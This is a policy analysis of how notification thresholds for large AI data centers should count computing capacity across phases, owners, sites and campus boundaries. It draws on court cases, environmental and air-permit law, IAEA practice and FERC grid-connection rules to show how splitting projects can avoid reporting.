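# Splitting AI Computing Capacity Across Buildings, Owners and Sites to Stay Below Notification Thresholds

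## What a notification threshold counts and how a project can fall below it

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run AI models. The largest can draw more electricity than a city. The computing equipment at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

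Researchers have proposed rules that would require whoever builds or runs a large AI facility to report it to an authority, and the US government once drafted such rules. A rule like this needs a notification threshold, the size at which the duty to report begins. Its drafters must also decide what to count toward the threshold. They could count a single building, a campus (a group of buildings on the same or neighboring land), everything one company controls, or every chip on one network. Their choice can determine whether a very large project has to report at all.

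### Why ask for notice before construction

One reason to require notification before a site opens is that construction is fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of facility power. An authority that first hears of a site when it opens has lost the months in which it could have arranged access for inspectors.

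A building is also easier to check during construction. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors compare a nuclear plant with the design its government has declared, a practice called design information verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests similar checks to make sure that AI data centers have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

Governments may simply want to know what exists. The US Commerce Department's stated reasons for proposing a reporting rule in 2024 were about defense. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said reports would "help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

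Treaty partners would have a harder problem because they don't trust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs. Each government would register its chip clusters (sets of AI chips networked to work on one task) within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A duty to announce buildings would begin much earlier than these duties, before any chips were installed.

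Notification can supply information that outside observation misses, especially about smaller facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes from earlier work that satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above about 10 megawatts, and Epoch AI already covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity across 86 sites. But outside estimates are rough. Epoch AI reports that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is too imprecise to show whether a site near the threshold is above it. Images also reveal little about who will use the chips. Outside observation gets worse as facilities get smaller, so it is weakest for the small facilities that make up a divided project.

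A notification threshold exempts those below it from the burden of reporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes first excluding as much hardware as possible on the ground that it couldn't support a large training run, mainly to cut the cost of verification and spare people such as the owner of a personal computer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A threshold at the lower figure would therefore cover roughly 8 to 90 times as many data centers.

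### Operations per second, H100-equivalents and megawatts

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, and a facility's capacity is the number of operations its chips can perform per second at peak. The US proposal of 2024 used both measures, with thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). A cluster exactly at its threshold could train a model exactly at its threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real chips run well below their peak and would need longer.

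Because 10^20 is hard to picture, analysts often count in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip made by Nvidia, and it can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. So:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so about 50,600 of them reach the same 10^20. A rule that didn't specify precision would therefore be ambiguous by a factor of two. A site with 70,000 H100s would be below the threshold at 16 bits and well above it at 8 bits. The H100-equivalent also depends on the precision used to compare chips. Scher and colleagues define it by 16-bit speed, or by a measure that multiplies speed by bit length, while Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. These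 methods agree for the H100 but can disagree for chips whose 8-bit speed isn't twice their 16-bit speed.

Existing proposals set very different thresholds in these units. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten found thresholds in only four of the eight proposals they compared. Two of those four would require a license, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' starting at 10^17 operations per second (about 100 H100s at 16 bits) and Anthony Aguirre's at 10^18 (about 1,000), with outright caps at 10^19 and 10^20.

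The third unit is the megawatt, which is the easiest for utilities and satellite analysts to work with. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that servers and building overhead can bring that to about 1,500 watts per chip, so 101,000 H100s would need roughly 150 megawatts. A separate Epoch AI analysis of newer Nvidia systems puts total facility power at 2.44 times chip power, which would raise the figure to about 170 megawatts.

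Power is an imperfect measure of computing capacity, though, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts each before cooling. An H100 needs less than that even with cooling included. A site with older or less efficient chips would therefore reach a threshold in megawatts at a lower computing capacity. The threshold also has to specify whether it counts the power of the computing equipment or of the whole facility. By default, Epoch AI estimates a facility's peak power by multiplying the power of its computing equipment by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others.

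### The counting unit

The counting unit is the thing whose capacity a regulator adds up and compares with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, or 101,000 H100s, and three neighboring buildings hold 60,000 H100s each. If the unit is the building, nobody has to report. If it is the campus, the total is 180,000 H100s and there is a duty to report. If the same three buildings each have a different owner, a rule that counts by owner requires no report, while a rule that counts by network requires one as long as the buildings share a network.

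Aggregation means adding several buildings, phases or sites together before comparing the total with the threshold. Splitting is the opposite, dividing one project so that each part falls below the threshold. A lower threshold requires more parts. With a threshold of 101,000 H100s, two parts are enough for the 180,000 chips in the example. With the 16-H100 threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, it would take 11,250 parts, too many to pass off as an ordinary construction plan. A low threshold can therefore partly make up for a badly chosen counting unit, but it requires many more filings and a search for small clusters that Scher and colleagues expect to be difficult.

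### Splitting over time, among owners and over distance

A project can be split into phases over time. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site had about 65,000 H100-equivalents in late 2024 and about 140,000 by May 2026, and that it should reach about 220,000 in early 2027. A rule with a threshold of 100,000 that counted only the first phase would have missed the site.

A project's computing capacity can be split among owners. Epoch AI lists a data center in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, and separately lists an expansion there that belongs to Microsoft.

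A project can also split its computing capacity across distance. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on chips in more than one data center (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*), though how far apart the sites were is not public.

These can overlap. The Oracle part of Abilene has itself grown in steps, from about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 to about 510,000 in May 2026.

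Companies can have ordinary reasons to split capacity across sites and build it in stages. The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts and may need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and Kryś and colleagues say companies use several sites because that much power is hard to find in one place. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, a sum that is easier to raise and spend in stages. Land and construction crews also become available in stages. According to Quartz (2026), developers now design projects that begin at 100 to 300 megawatts and leave room for much more. A data center filled with H100s would reach the 10^20 threshold at about 150 to 170 megawatts, so an ordinary first phase could fall above or below it.

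Deliberate splitting to avoid a reporting duty is called structuring. The term comes from money-laundering law, where it means breaking up cash transactions so that none reaches the size a bank must report. Kryś and colleagues use "compute structuring" for dividing one training run among several cloud providers so that no provider sees the whole. They don't claim to know how likely anyone is to try it. For data centers there is hardly any evidence either way, because most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, which has had no AI notice rule since January 2025, and most of the growth on the list came after that. The phases at Omaha and the two owners at Abilene are therefore very unlikely to be attempts to avoid a filing requirement.

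Scher and colleagues include an anti-avoidance clause, which bars governments from breaking up or reassigning sets of chips to evade the duty to declare them. The clause depends on intent, which is hard to prove when an honest builder and an evasive one would produce the same site plan. An innocent split also leaves the authority just as uninformed as a deliberate one. It seems better to choose a counting unit that gives the right result whatever the builder intended, and to keep the anti-avoidance clause for the remaining cases.

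### The law as of December 2026

No international notice regime for AI facilities is in force. The eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are all proposals, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that officials from ten countries signed a statement on AI hardware and security in November 2026, but its aim is to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology, not to provide notice of construction.

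The United States came closest to a national rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reporting of computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second. Harned noted in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the order counted capacity within a single data center, so training spread over several sites might not trigger it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, halting its requirements for AI developers (Bloomberg Government, *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*, 2025). A further order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

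That left the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal, which would have required quarterly reports on any plans for the next six months that met the order's thresholds. A gigawatt site takes a year or more to build, so many first reports would have arrived with construction well under way. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not finalized. The entry is based on a November 2024 copy, but no final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed.

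Later US measures have not filled the gap. An executive order from June 2026 does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In September 2026, Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed to a pact that provides for independent audits but is voluntary, and that came with a promise of support for building data centers faster, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

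The thresholds that apply to data centers today come mostly from electricity, environmental and building law. A large site needs a grid connection, permits for its generators and permission to build, and the size of the project often determines which rules apply. Virginia, for instance, approved a separate electricity rate class for very large customers in November 2025. Legislators and regulators wrote these rules to protect ratepayers, air quality and neighbors, without AI training in mind. But they have had to decide for decades when two generators or two buildings count as one project, and drafters of arms control treaties have faced similar questions about weapons and sites. Most of the evidence on splitting therefore comes from fields other than AI, and some of it will apply poorly to AI because a training run is not tied to a place the way a power line or a smokestack is.

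## Building in phases: counting what is built or what is planned

A company that builds a campus in stages usually seeks approval for one stage at a time. For example, under a notification threshold of 101,000 H100s, a developer might plan four phases of 40,000 each and open one a year. Each application is below the threshold, but by the end of the third year the site holds 120,000 chips. If the rule compares each phase with the threshold separately, the developer never has to report, simply by building on a normal schedule.

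Ireland required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only when the new or extended area reached 50 hectares. In 1999 the European Court of Justice found Ireland in breach of EU environmental law, in part because size limits like this one ignored the combined effect of many small projects. The court did not have to find that anyone had split a project on purpose. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever undergone an assessment, although machines had made extraction far more intensive.

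### Installed capacity, planned capacity and full build-out

Drafters can fix this by changing what the total includes, and each choice leads to a different notice date. Full build-out means a project's capacity once all its planned phases are finished. The table applies five versions of the rule to the four-phase campus, assuming each phase takes a year to build and opens at the end of that year.

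| What the rule compares with 101,000 chips | When the developer must notify | What is on the site by then |
|---|---|---|
| Each phase alone | Never | Eventually all four phases |
| Installed capacity | End of year 3 | Three phases, 120,000 chips |
| Installed capacity plus plans for the next six months | Middle of year 3 | Two phases, with the third half built |
| Installed capacity plus plans for the next two years | End of year 1 | One phase |
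| Full build-out | Before construction starts | Nothing |

Installed capacity is the easiest to check because it depends on which chips are present, so nobody has to guess at a company's intentions. But a notice based on installed capacity comes too late for inspections during construction.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar dispute with Iran over when a government must report a new nuclear plant. Its older rule required governments to submit design information 180 days before nuclear material reached a plant. In 1992 the agency moved the deadline to the moment a government decides to build. Iran accepted the change in 2003, renounced it in 2007, and disclosed its Fordow enrichment plant in September 2009, when construction was well advanced. Iranian officials said the 180-day rule applied and that they had disclosed the plant earlier than it required. The IAEA replied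 that Iran could not return to the old rule on its own.

A rule that counts plans within a fixed period works only if the period is longer than the time it takes to build. The six months in the 2024 US proposal would be too short for a large site, while two years would cover most single phases. The drafters would still have to define "planned", because a company can put off a formal decision until just before the period begins. A signed grid agreement or a chip order is better evidence of a plan than a board resolution, because the company needs these to build and can't delay them for long.

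Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site passed 101,000 H100-equivalents between late 2024 and May 2026. A rule that counts installed capacity would have required notice only then. A rule that also counts capacity planned for the next two years would have required it by late 2024 at the latest if Google had already planned the growth, but whether it had is not public.

Counting full build-out gives the earliest notice, but a developer asks for a grid connection long before it chooses its chips. At the start, it can usually state its full build-out in megawatts but can only guess at operations per second. A company can also raise a site's computing capacity without new construction by replacing old chips with newer ones. A full build-out notice would therefore probably have to start in megawatts and add computing capacity later.

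### Identifying the project before the permits: Imperial County

A law can require the authority to identify the whole project before deciding whether it passes the threshold. California's environmental law works this way, and in September 2026 a judge applied it to an AI data center.

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it, but only where they have some discretion. Approvals that only involve checking an application against fixed criteria are called ministerial and are exempt. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wanted to build a data center complex of nearly a million square feet and 330 megawatts next to a residential neighborhood in Imperial County. That is enough power for roughly 200,000 H100s, about twice the 2024 US threshold. The company designed the project to meet the county's zoning so that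 it would avoid a long CEQA analysis, according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026). "Our whole goal is speed," the project's developer, the lawyer Sebastian Rucci, told KPBS, the San Diego public broadcaster.

Imperial County gave its approvals one at a time. On November 3, 2025, it approved a grading application, with conditions. On April 7, 2026, its Board of Supervisors approved a lot merger. The county's exemption notice, *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026), describes combining five parcels and a public road into a single site of about 75 acres for a future "Data Center Complex". The county classed these steps as exempt. The City of Imperial, which borders the site, called this a "serial ministerial approval process" and sued in December 2025. The Sierra Club joined the case the following May.

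Local reports differ on when the judge ruled because he issued a tentative decision and then a final one. L. Brooks Anderholt of the Imperial County Superior Court issued the tentative decision on August 31. *Judge preparing to halt massive Imperial County data center, order environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) reported it as tentative, while *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review* (Dodd, 2026) called it a ruling. He issued the final decision on September 9, and KPBS covered it that day in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026).

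Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026) quotes the judge, Anderholt, from KPBS and Courthouse News Service. "Before classifying individual permits, the agency must identify the CEQA project," he wrote, and agencies "may not divide one integrated development into smaller pieces to avoid environmental review". He required an environmental impact report on the whole data center but did not ban it. The Sierra Club and a lawyer for the city say the county therefore has to start again.

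In the tentative decision, as quoted in the parties' court filings, Anderholt relied on California's CEQA guidelines, which define a project as "the whole of an action" that may change the environment. The guidelines treat a project as discretionary if one approval within it mixes ministerial and discretionary elements. Anderholt found that the grading rules left the county some discretion, and that the merger and the road closure belonged to the same "integrated Project". He therefore did not need to decide whether closing the road would have been exempt by itself.

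In Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision* (2026), Rucci argued that the whole-project approach decides only whether CEQA applies and gives the county no new power over the parts. He also argued that an official who can control only how a company moves dirt cannot make its data center smaller or quieter, so a study would serve no purpose. These are serious arguments about permits, but they have much less force against a duty to notify, because a notice is meant to inform the authority whether or not it can refuse anything.

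Rucci also said that the company had cut the planned number of natural gas generators to 20 before the April vote, down from the 132 mentioned in the judge's tentative decision. The challengers replied in Sierra Club and City of Imperial's *Petitioners Joint Opposition to Real Parties’ First and Amended Objections* (2026) that there was no credible evidence of the cut, and that the judge had not relied on an exact number anyway. The 330 megawatts and the 132 generators work out to 2.5 megawatts each, so 20 generators of that size would supply 50 megawatts. An authority that measured the project by its backup power would have recorded an 85% drop, though the plan for the computing halls might not have changed. An AI notice rule would face the same problem, so it needs to say which document fixes the size of the project, and on what date.

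The decision is from a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other California courts, and Rucci said he would seek a new trial and then appeal. The facts were also unusually easy, since the county's own exemption notice gave the data center as the reason for the merger. CEQA has no megawatt threshold here, but the order of the steps is still relevant to notification thresholds, because officials who classify the pieces first can approve a very large project without ever reviewing it as a whole.

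### Later phases that may never come: Apple at Athenry

The pieces in Imperial County were all parts of one complex, and the company had no use for a merged lot or a graded field without the data center. Phases are often different, because the first can run for years without the second.

In April 2015, Apple applied to build a data center at Athenry, in the west of Ireland. Its masterplan showed eight data halls over 15 years, at a cost of €850 million. On August 11, 2016, the national planning board, An Bord Pleanála, gave permission for one hall and its grid connection. Two local residents, Sinéad Fitzpatrick and Allan Daly, went to court, arguing that the board should have assessed the environmental impact of all eight.

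Opponents of Apple's proposed data centre in Athenry lost in the High Court in 2017. The Clare Champion's *Court supports €850 million Apple development in Athenry* reports that Justice Paul McDermott noted that Apple had described each hall as a "stand alone development" and that the other seven might or might not go ahead. He found that the planning board would have been wrong to speculate about future contingencies, according to Irish Legal News' *Court rejects application brought against proposed Apple data centre in Athenry*.

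The residents appealed, and in April 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeal in *Fitzpatrick v an Bord Pleanála*. Justice Mary Finlay Geoghegan held that the board had to fully assess only the development Apple had applied to build, but also had to take account of the later phases in the masterplan as far as was practically possible at the time. The court found that the board had done enough. EU and Irish law tie the assessment to an application for permission, and each later hall would need its own application and assessment once Apple had settled the details.

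In an earlier case, in 2014, the Irish High Court held that a wind farm and its grid connection were a single project because the turbines served no purpose without the connection. Imperial County's lot merger resembles that grid connection, but Apple's second hall does not, since the first hall could have worked without it.

Athenry does not, however, justify limiting a notice rule to the current phase. The Irish courts were reluctant to require an environmental assessment of later phases because assessing a hall that nobody has designed would be mostly guesswork about traffic, noise and wildlife. A notice needs far less information, perhaps the number of halls, the megawatts and the expected dates, and Apple's masterplan had most of that. The Supreme Court's requirement to say what one practically can about later phases is close to what a good notice form should cover.

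### Proving that successive changes belong together

In both cases, a document linked the pieces. Regulators often lack such a document, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has spent decades on that problem.

Under the Clean Air Act, a large plant needs a federal permit before it makes a change that would significantly raise its emissions. For nitrogen oxides, which gas generators produce, the threshold is 40 tons a year. Two changes that each add 25 tons a year exceed the threshold only if they count as one project.

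In January 2009 the EPA said that it would add changes together when they are "substantially related", meaning that they have an apparent technical or economic connection. Either one change depends on the other, or each could work alone but would lose much of its benefit. Timing alone doesn't establish a connection, so two changes in the same month may be unrelated. If three or more years separate them, the EPA presumes that they are separate projects unless there is evidence otherwise, such as a company's plan for a phased investment whose stages depend on each other to pay off. Changes less than three years apart are not presumed to be related. The agency suspended this test within weeks, proposed to revoke it in 2010, and brought it back into force in November 2018.

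The regulator carries most of the burden of proof, but most of the evidence is in the company's files. A 1993 EPA memo about a 3M plant in Maplewood, Minnesota, lists what officials should look for: several small permit applications within a short time, requests for funding, forecasts of demand, and statements by company representatives about their plans. An agency with subpoena powers can get this evidence, but an international body probably could not.

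The test would also give uneven results for AI data centers. Halls that share a substation are easy to treat as one project. Identical halls with separate power supplies are harder, because each could be profitable without the others, even if a company plans to train one model on all of them. The three-year presumption also favors slow building. At Athenry, eight halls over 15 years would have meant a new one about every two years, so the first and third would have opened nearly four years apart. Apple's masterplan would have been strong evidence against the presumption, but a company with no written plan would be in a better position.

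Under a notice rule, the authority could presume that phases on one site belong together and require a developer who disagrees to explain why. This seems fair because the developer already has the documents and, if its explanation is rejected, only has to file a form.

### Counting expansions and looking back

Some rules add up capacity regardless of whether the phases are related. They commonly apply to "new or expanded" facilities, a phrase that can mean two different things.

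It can mean that the size of the expansion has to pass the threshold. The Irish peat rule worked like that, and each extension of less than 50 hectares escaped. Or an expansion can trigger a count of everything on the site. Texas chose this approach in Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large electricity users. Its grid connection standards apply to a customer who asks for a new or expanded connection if the total load at the site would exceed a threshold, which the law sets at 75 megawatts unless regulators choose a lower one. A site with 60 megawatts that adds 30 falls under the Texas standards, because its total is 90. If the law had counted only the expansion, the site would have been well short. (How the drafters define a site matters a great deal here, and is a problem of its own.)

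If the whole site counts, an old campus just below the threshold would have to notify when it added a single rack of servers. A look-back period is a compromise that counts only the new phase and whatever else the company has added at the site in the past few years. Under a similar Clean Air Act rule, a large plant in an area with serious smog can treat an increase in emissions as negligible only if its net increases over five consecutive calendar years total no more than 25 tons.

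With a three-year look-back, the four-phase campus would have to give notice at its third phase, when the total reaches 120,000 chips at 40,000 per phase. A slower builder adding 33,000 chips a year would never install more than 99,000 in any three-year period, so it could have 330,000 chips on the site after ten years without giving notice. A count of the whole site would require notice in the fourth year. A longer look-back would catch more slow builders, but a ten-year period differs little from a full count because chips rarely stay in service that long.

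A look-back period is less justified for AI than for air pollution. Air regulators use one partly because plants are decades old and their past emissions are already part of background pollution levels. Hardly any AI campus of this size existed before 2023. A rule could instead count everything on the site whenever an expansion exceeds a minimum size, which would exempt a company adding a single rack but still cover one that builds slowly.

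### A duty to notify again

The rule has to require developers to recalculate their total whenever their plans grow. Otherwise, a developer could honestly plan a full build-out of 80,000 chips, stay below the threshold, and decide two years later to add 40,000 more without notifying the authority. The requirement has to cover developers whose first total was too small to report. The authority won't know about these developers, so they have to recalculate without a reminder.

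Drafters need to decide how much growth should require another notification from developers that have already notified. A fixed step, such as another 25% or another 50,000 H100-equivalents, would exclude small design changes. The regular register updates in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty make such a step unnecessary, but they cover existing clusters, and developers change their plans more often than they move chips.

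A project can also change in kind. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) describes a Nevada case in which the federal Bureau of Land Management approved a massive data center near Boulder City, treating it as "substantially the same" as a solar plant it had already reviewed. An administrative court in the Interior Department concluded that this was probably a mistake and temporarily revoked the authorization. The same could happen with AI notices. A company might declare a site as ordinary cloud storage and later fill it with AI chips, at the same address and with the same number of megawatts. A rule triggered only by growth in power would then require nothing further.

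### Plans that never happen

One objection to counting full build-out is that much of what developers plan never gets built. Apple withdrew from the Athenry project in May 2018, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's report on the judgment, and had built none of the eight halls. Rucci has said that he is looking at other sites for the Imperial County project. Electricity companies see this on a much larger scale. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, had requests for more than 30,000 megawatts of data center load. In 2025 Ohio regulators let it charge large new data centers for at least 85% of the power they ask for, whether or not they use it, and the requests fell to about 13,000 megawatts.

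An authority that counted every announced phase would fill its register with sites that don't exist. The consequences could be more serious under a treaty, where a government that saw 30 gigawatts planned across the border, and couldn't tell that more than half were speculative, might speed up its own construction.

The objection is strongest when crossing the threshold triggers a burdensome requirement. An environmental impact report can take a year or more, so courts are reasonable to hesitate before requiring one for a hall that may never exist. A notice is a small burden, and one for an abandoned project does little harm if the authority can tell that the project is abandoned.

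Staged notices would help with that. The developer would file a short statement when it first plans a project whose full build-out passes the threshold, and add detail as each phase becomes firm. Under the IAEA's 1992 rule, governments already send preliminary design information when they decide to build, and add to it as design and construction progress. For a campus, each notice could list committed phases separately from possible ones, counting a phase as committed once the developer has signed a grid agreement or started the foundations. Apple's notice would have listed one hall that it had applied to build and seven that it might build over 15 years, which is about as accurate as anyone could have been in 2016.

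An expiry rule would deal with planned phases that are never started. US federal air permits lapse if construction does not begin within 18 months. For a phased project, each phase has to begin within 18 months of its start date in the permit. Under a similar notice rule, a phase that did not start in time would drop out of the count, and nobody would have to prove that the developer had given up on it. The developer could revive the phase later by filing again, which would give the authority up-to-date information.

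Updating and expiry don't solve the opposite problem of a developer declaring too little. Developers declare their own full build-out, so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could describe two of its four phases and omit the other two. An authority can check the declaration against what the developer has told people it needs to convince, such as its utility. If a company declares 100 megawatts to the authority but requests 400 from its utility, the authority has good reason to ask about the difference. The larger figure doesn't prove that the company declared too little, because utility requests tend to be too high, as Ohio found.

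## Counting whole campuses instead of single buildings

A rule that counts every phase on a site works only if the developer and the authority agree on where the site ends. A single building is a poor unit for AI, because developers usually put several similar halls on one piece of land and operate them together. To count a whole campus, the authority needs a boundary, the capacity of each building inside it, and someone required to file the notice. It doesn't need to know how the company networks the halls or what it computes in them.

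Drafters can draw a campus's boundary in at least five ways. Suppose a company has four halls with 40,000 H100s each, and the threshold is 101,000. Halls A and B stand on one parcel and share a substation. Hall C is across a county road and has its own substation. Hall D is a mile and a half away and has a third substation. One crew guards and maintains A, B and C, while a contractor looks after D. The company's site plan shows all four.

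| Boundary test | Halls inside | Total H100s | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching parcels | A, B | 80,000 | No |
| Within one mile | A, B, C | 120,000 | Yes |
| Shared power connection | A, B | 80,000 | No |
| Shared services | A, B, C | 120,000 | Yes |
| One site plan | A, B, C, D | 160,000 | Yes |

### Where each boundary breaks

An authority can use land records to check whether parcels touch, without visiting. But a public road, a railway or a neighbor's strip of farmland can separate two halls that people there treat as one complex. The lot merger in Imperial County joined five parcels and a public road, so under a strict version of this test the same land could have been several sites in March 2026 and one site in May. US hazardous-waste regulations partly solve this by treating land on both sides of a public road as one site if the entrances meet at a crossroads, so that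 people cross the road instead of driving along it. Under that rule, Hall C would probably count as part of the site, but the rule wouldn't help where farmland separates the halls.

A fixed distance does not depend on roads or land titles, and an analyst can measure it on a satellite image. The drafters still have to specify which points to measure between. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana covers about 2,250 acres, or 3.5 square miles. If it were square, each side would be almost 1.9 miles long, so two halls on one campus could be more than a mile apart. The drafters also have to decide how to treat chains of halls. If three halls of 40,000 chips each stand in a line, 0.9 miles apart, a circle with a one-mile radius around the middle hall contains 120,000 chips, but the same circle around either end hall contains only 80,000. The rule has to specify whether all three count as one site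 because both end halls are within a mile of the middle one. If they do, and the rule applies regardless of ownership, a chain of neighbors could join much of a busy data center district into one site.

One test is to treat halls that share a power connection as a single campus. The utility knows which halls share one, often years before they are built. But the test fails when a campus has two substations, and it can group unrelated customers that share a substation. A campus that runs on its own gas turbines may have no grid connection.

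Shared services, such as security, cooling and maintenance, come closest to what people ordinarily mean by a campus. Most of the evidence is in contracts and staffing records, so the authority has to ask the company for it. The result can also be arbitrary. If the contractor at Hall D took over the other three halls, the total would rise from 120,000 to 160,000 with no new chips. A colocation provider, which rents space, power and cooling to several companies, provides shared services to tenants who may have nothing else in common.

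The site plan gives the earliest notice because it includes phases that have not been built yet. But the developer writes it, and a campus that spans two counties will usually have two separate plans.

All five tests can fail at a state border, because a state authority's jurisdiction ends there. xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, gets power from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the company has announced another data center. If each state ran its own notice rule, each would be notified of only part of the project. A national rule would solve this within one country, but a treaty could have the same problem at an international border, where each government declares only what is on its own territory.

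### "A single site" in electricity rules

Electricity regulators face the same problem, because a very large customer can strain the grid and leave other customers paying for upgrades. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission in the United States. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators, which run the high-voltage network across much of the country, to defend their existing rules for large customers or propose new ones.

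FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) is the version for PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. In it, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts, and "located at a single site behind one or more points of interconnection".

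A point of interconnection is the place where a customer's wires meet the grid. A large campus may have several, for backup or because one substation can't carry the whole load. If FERC had counted each connection separately, a 120-megawatt campus with three 40-megawatt connections would not have counted as a large load. The closing words of the definition make the number of connections irrelevant, so the campus counts as a single 120-megawatt load.

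FERC left "single site" undefined. It also excluded data centers that connect on a power plant's side of the grid connection, because it is handling those in a separate case. An AI notice rule that copied this definition would exempt any campus connected this way, however large.

The definition is a preliminary finding, and each operator may propose its own if it can justify it, as the National Law Review notes. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, had already proposed one in October 2025. That definition also refers to load "at a single site", with a threshold of 10 megawatts for lower-voltage connections and 50 for higher ones, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025). MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, starts at 50 megawatts. It also classes a large load as "computational"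 if at least 25 megawatts go to information technology equipment, Howland (2026) reported in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*. An AI rule that counted megawatts would need a filter like MISO's to avoid requiring notices from steelworks.

PJM went furthest in defining a site. In a filing of August 13, PJM (2026) proposed to treat all affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius as a single electrical site and add up their peak loads, to "avoid any gamesmanship from splitting up a Large Load into smaller loads". Three 40-megawatt data centers owned by one company within that radius would have counted as 120 megawatts. PJM planned to explain later in its manuals how to measure the mile, and to keep consulting about unaffiliated neighbors whose combined load exceeds 50 megawatts.

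PJM also proposed a registry of large loads, which would have come close to an AI notice register. Each entry would have listed the site's location, peak load, backup generation, and the start date of each increment of load. POWER's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that state regulators, utilities and FERC would have had access, and the public would have seen only totals. Of the 66 stakeholders who answered a PJM poll, 82% agreed that registration was necessary.

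FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC thought the scheme for cutting off large loads during a shortage intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. Neither objection is about whether a one-mile boundary is a sensible way to define a site.

The grid operators filed their replies to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposes to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand and cost transparency, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes quite different plans from five operators. RMI, an energy research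 group, lists December 15 as the response deadline, so the federal definition of a site was still open in early December. A parallel effort may produce a register of computational loads sooner. FERC has told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, to develop criteria for registering these loads, and NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals on them in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

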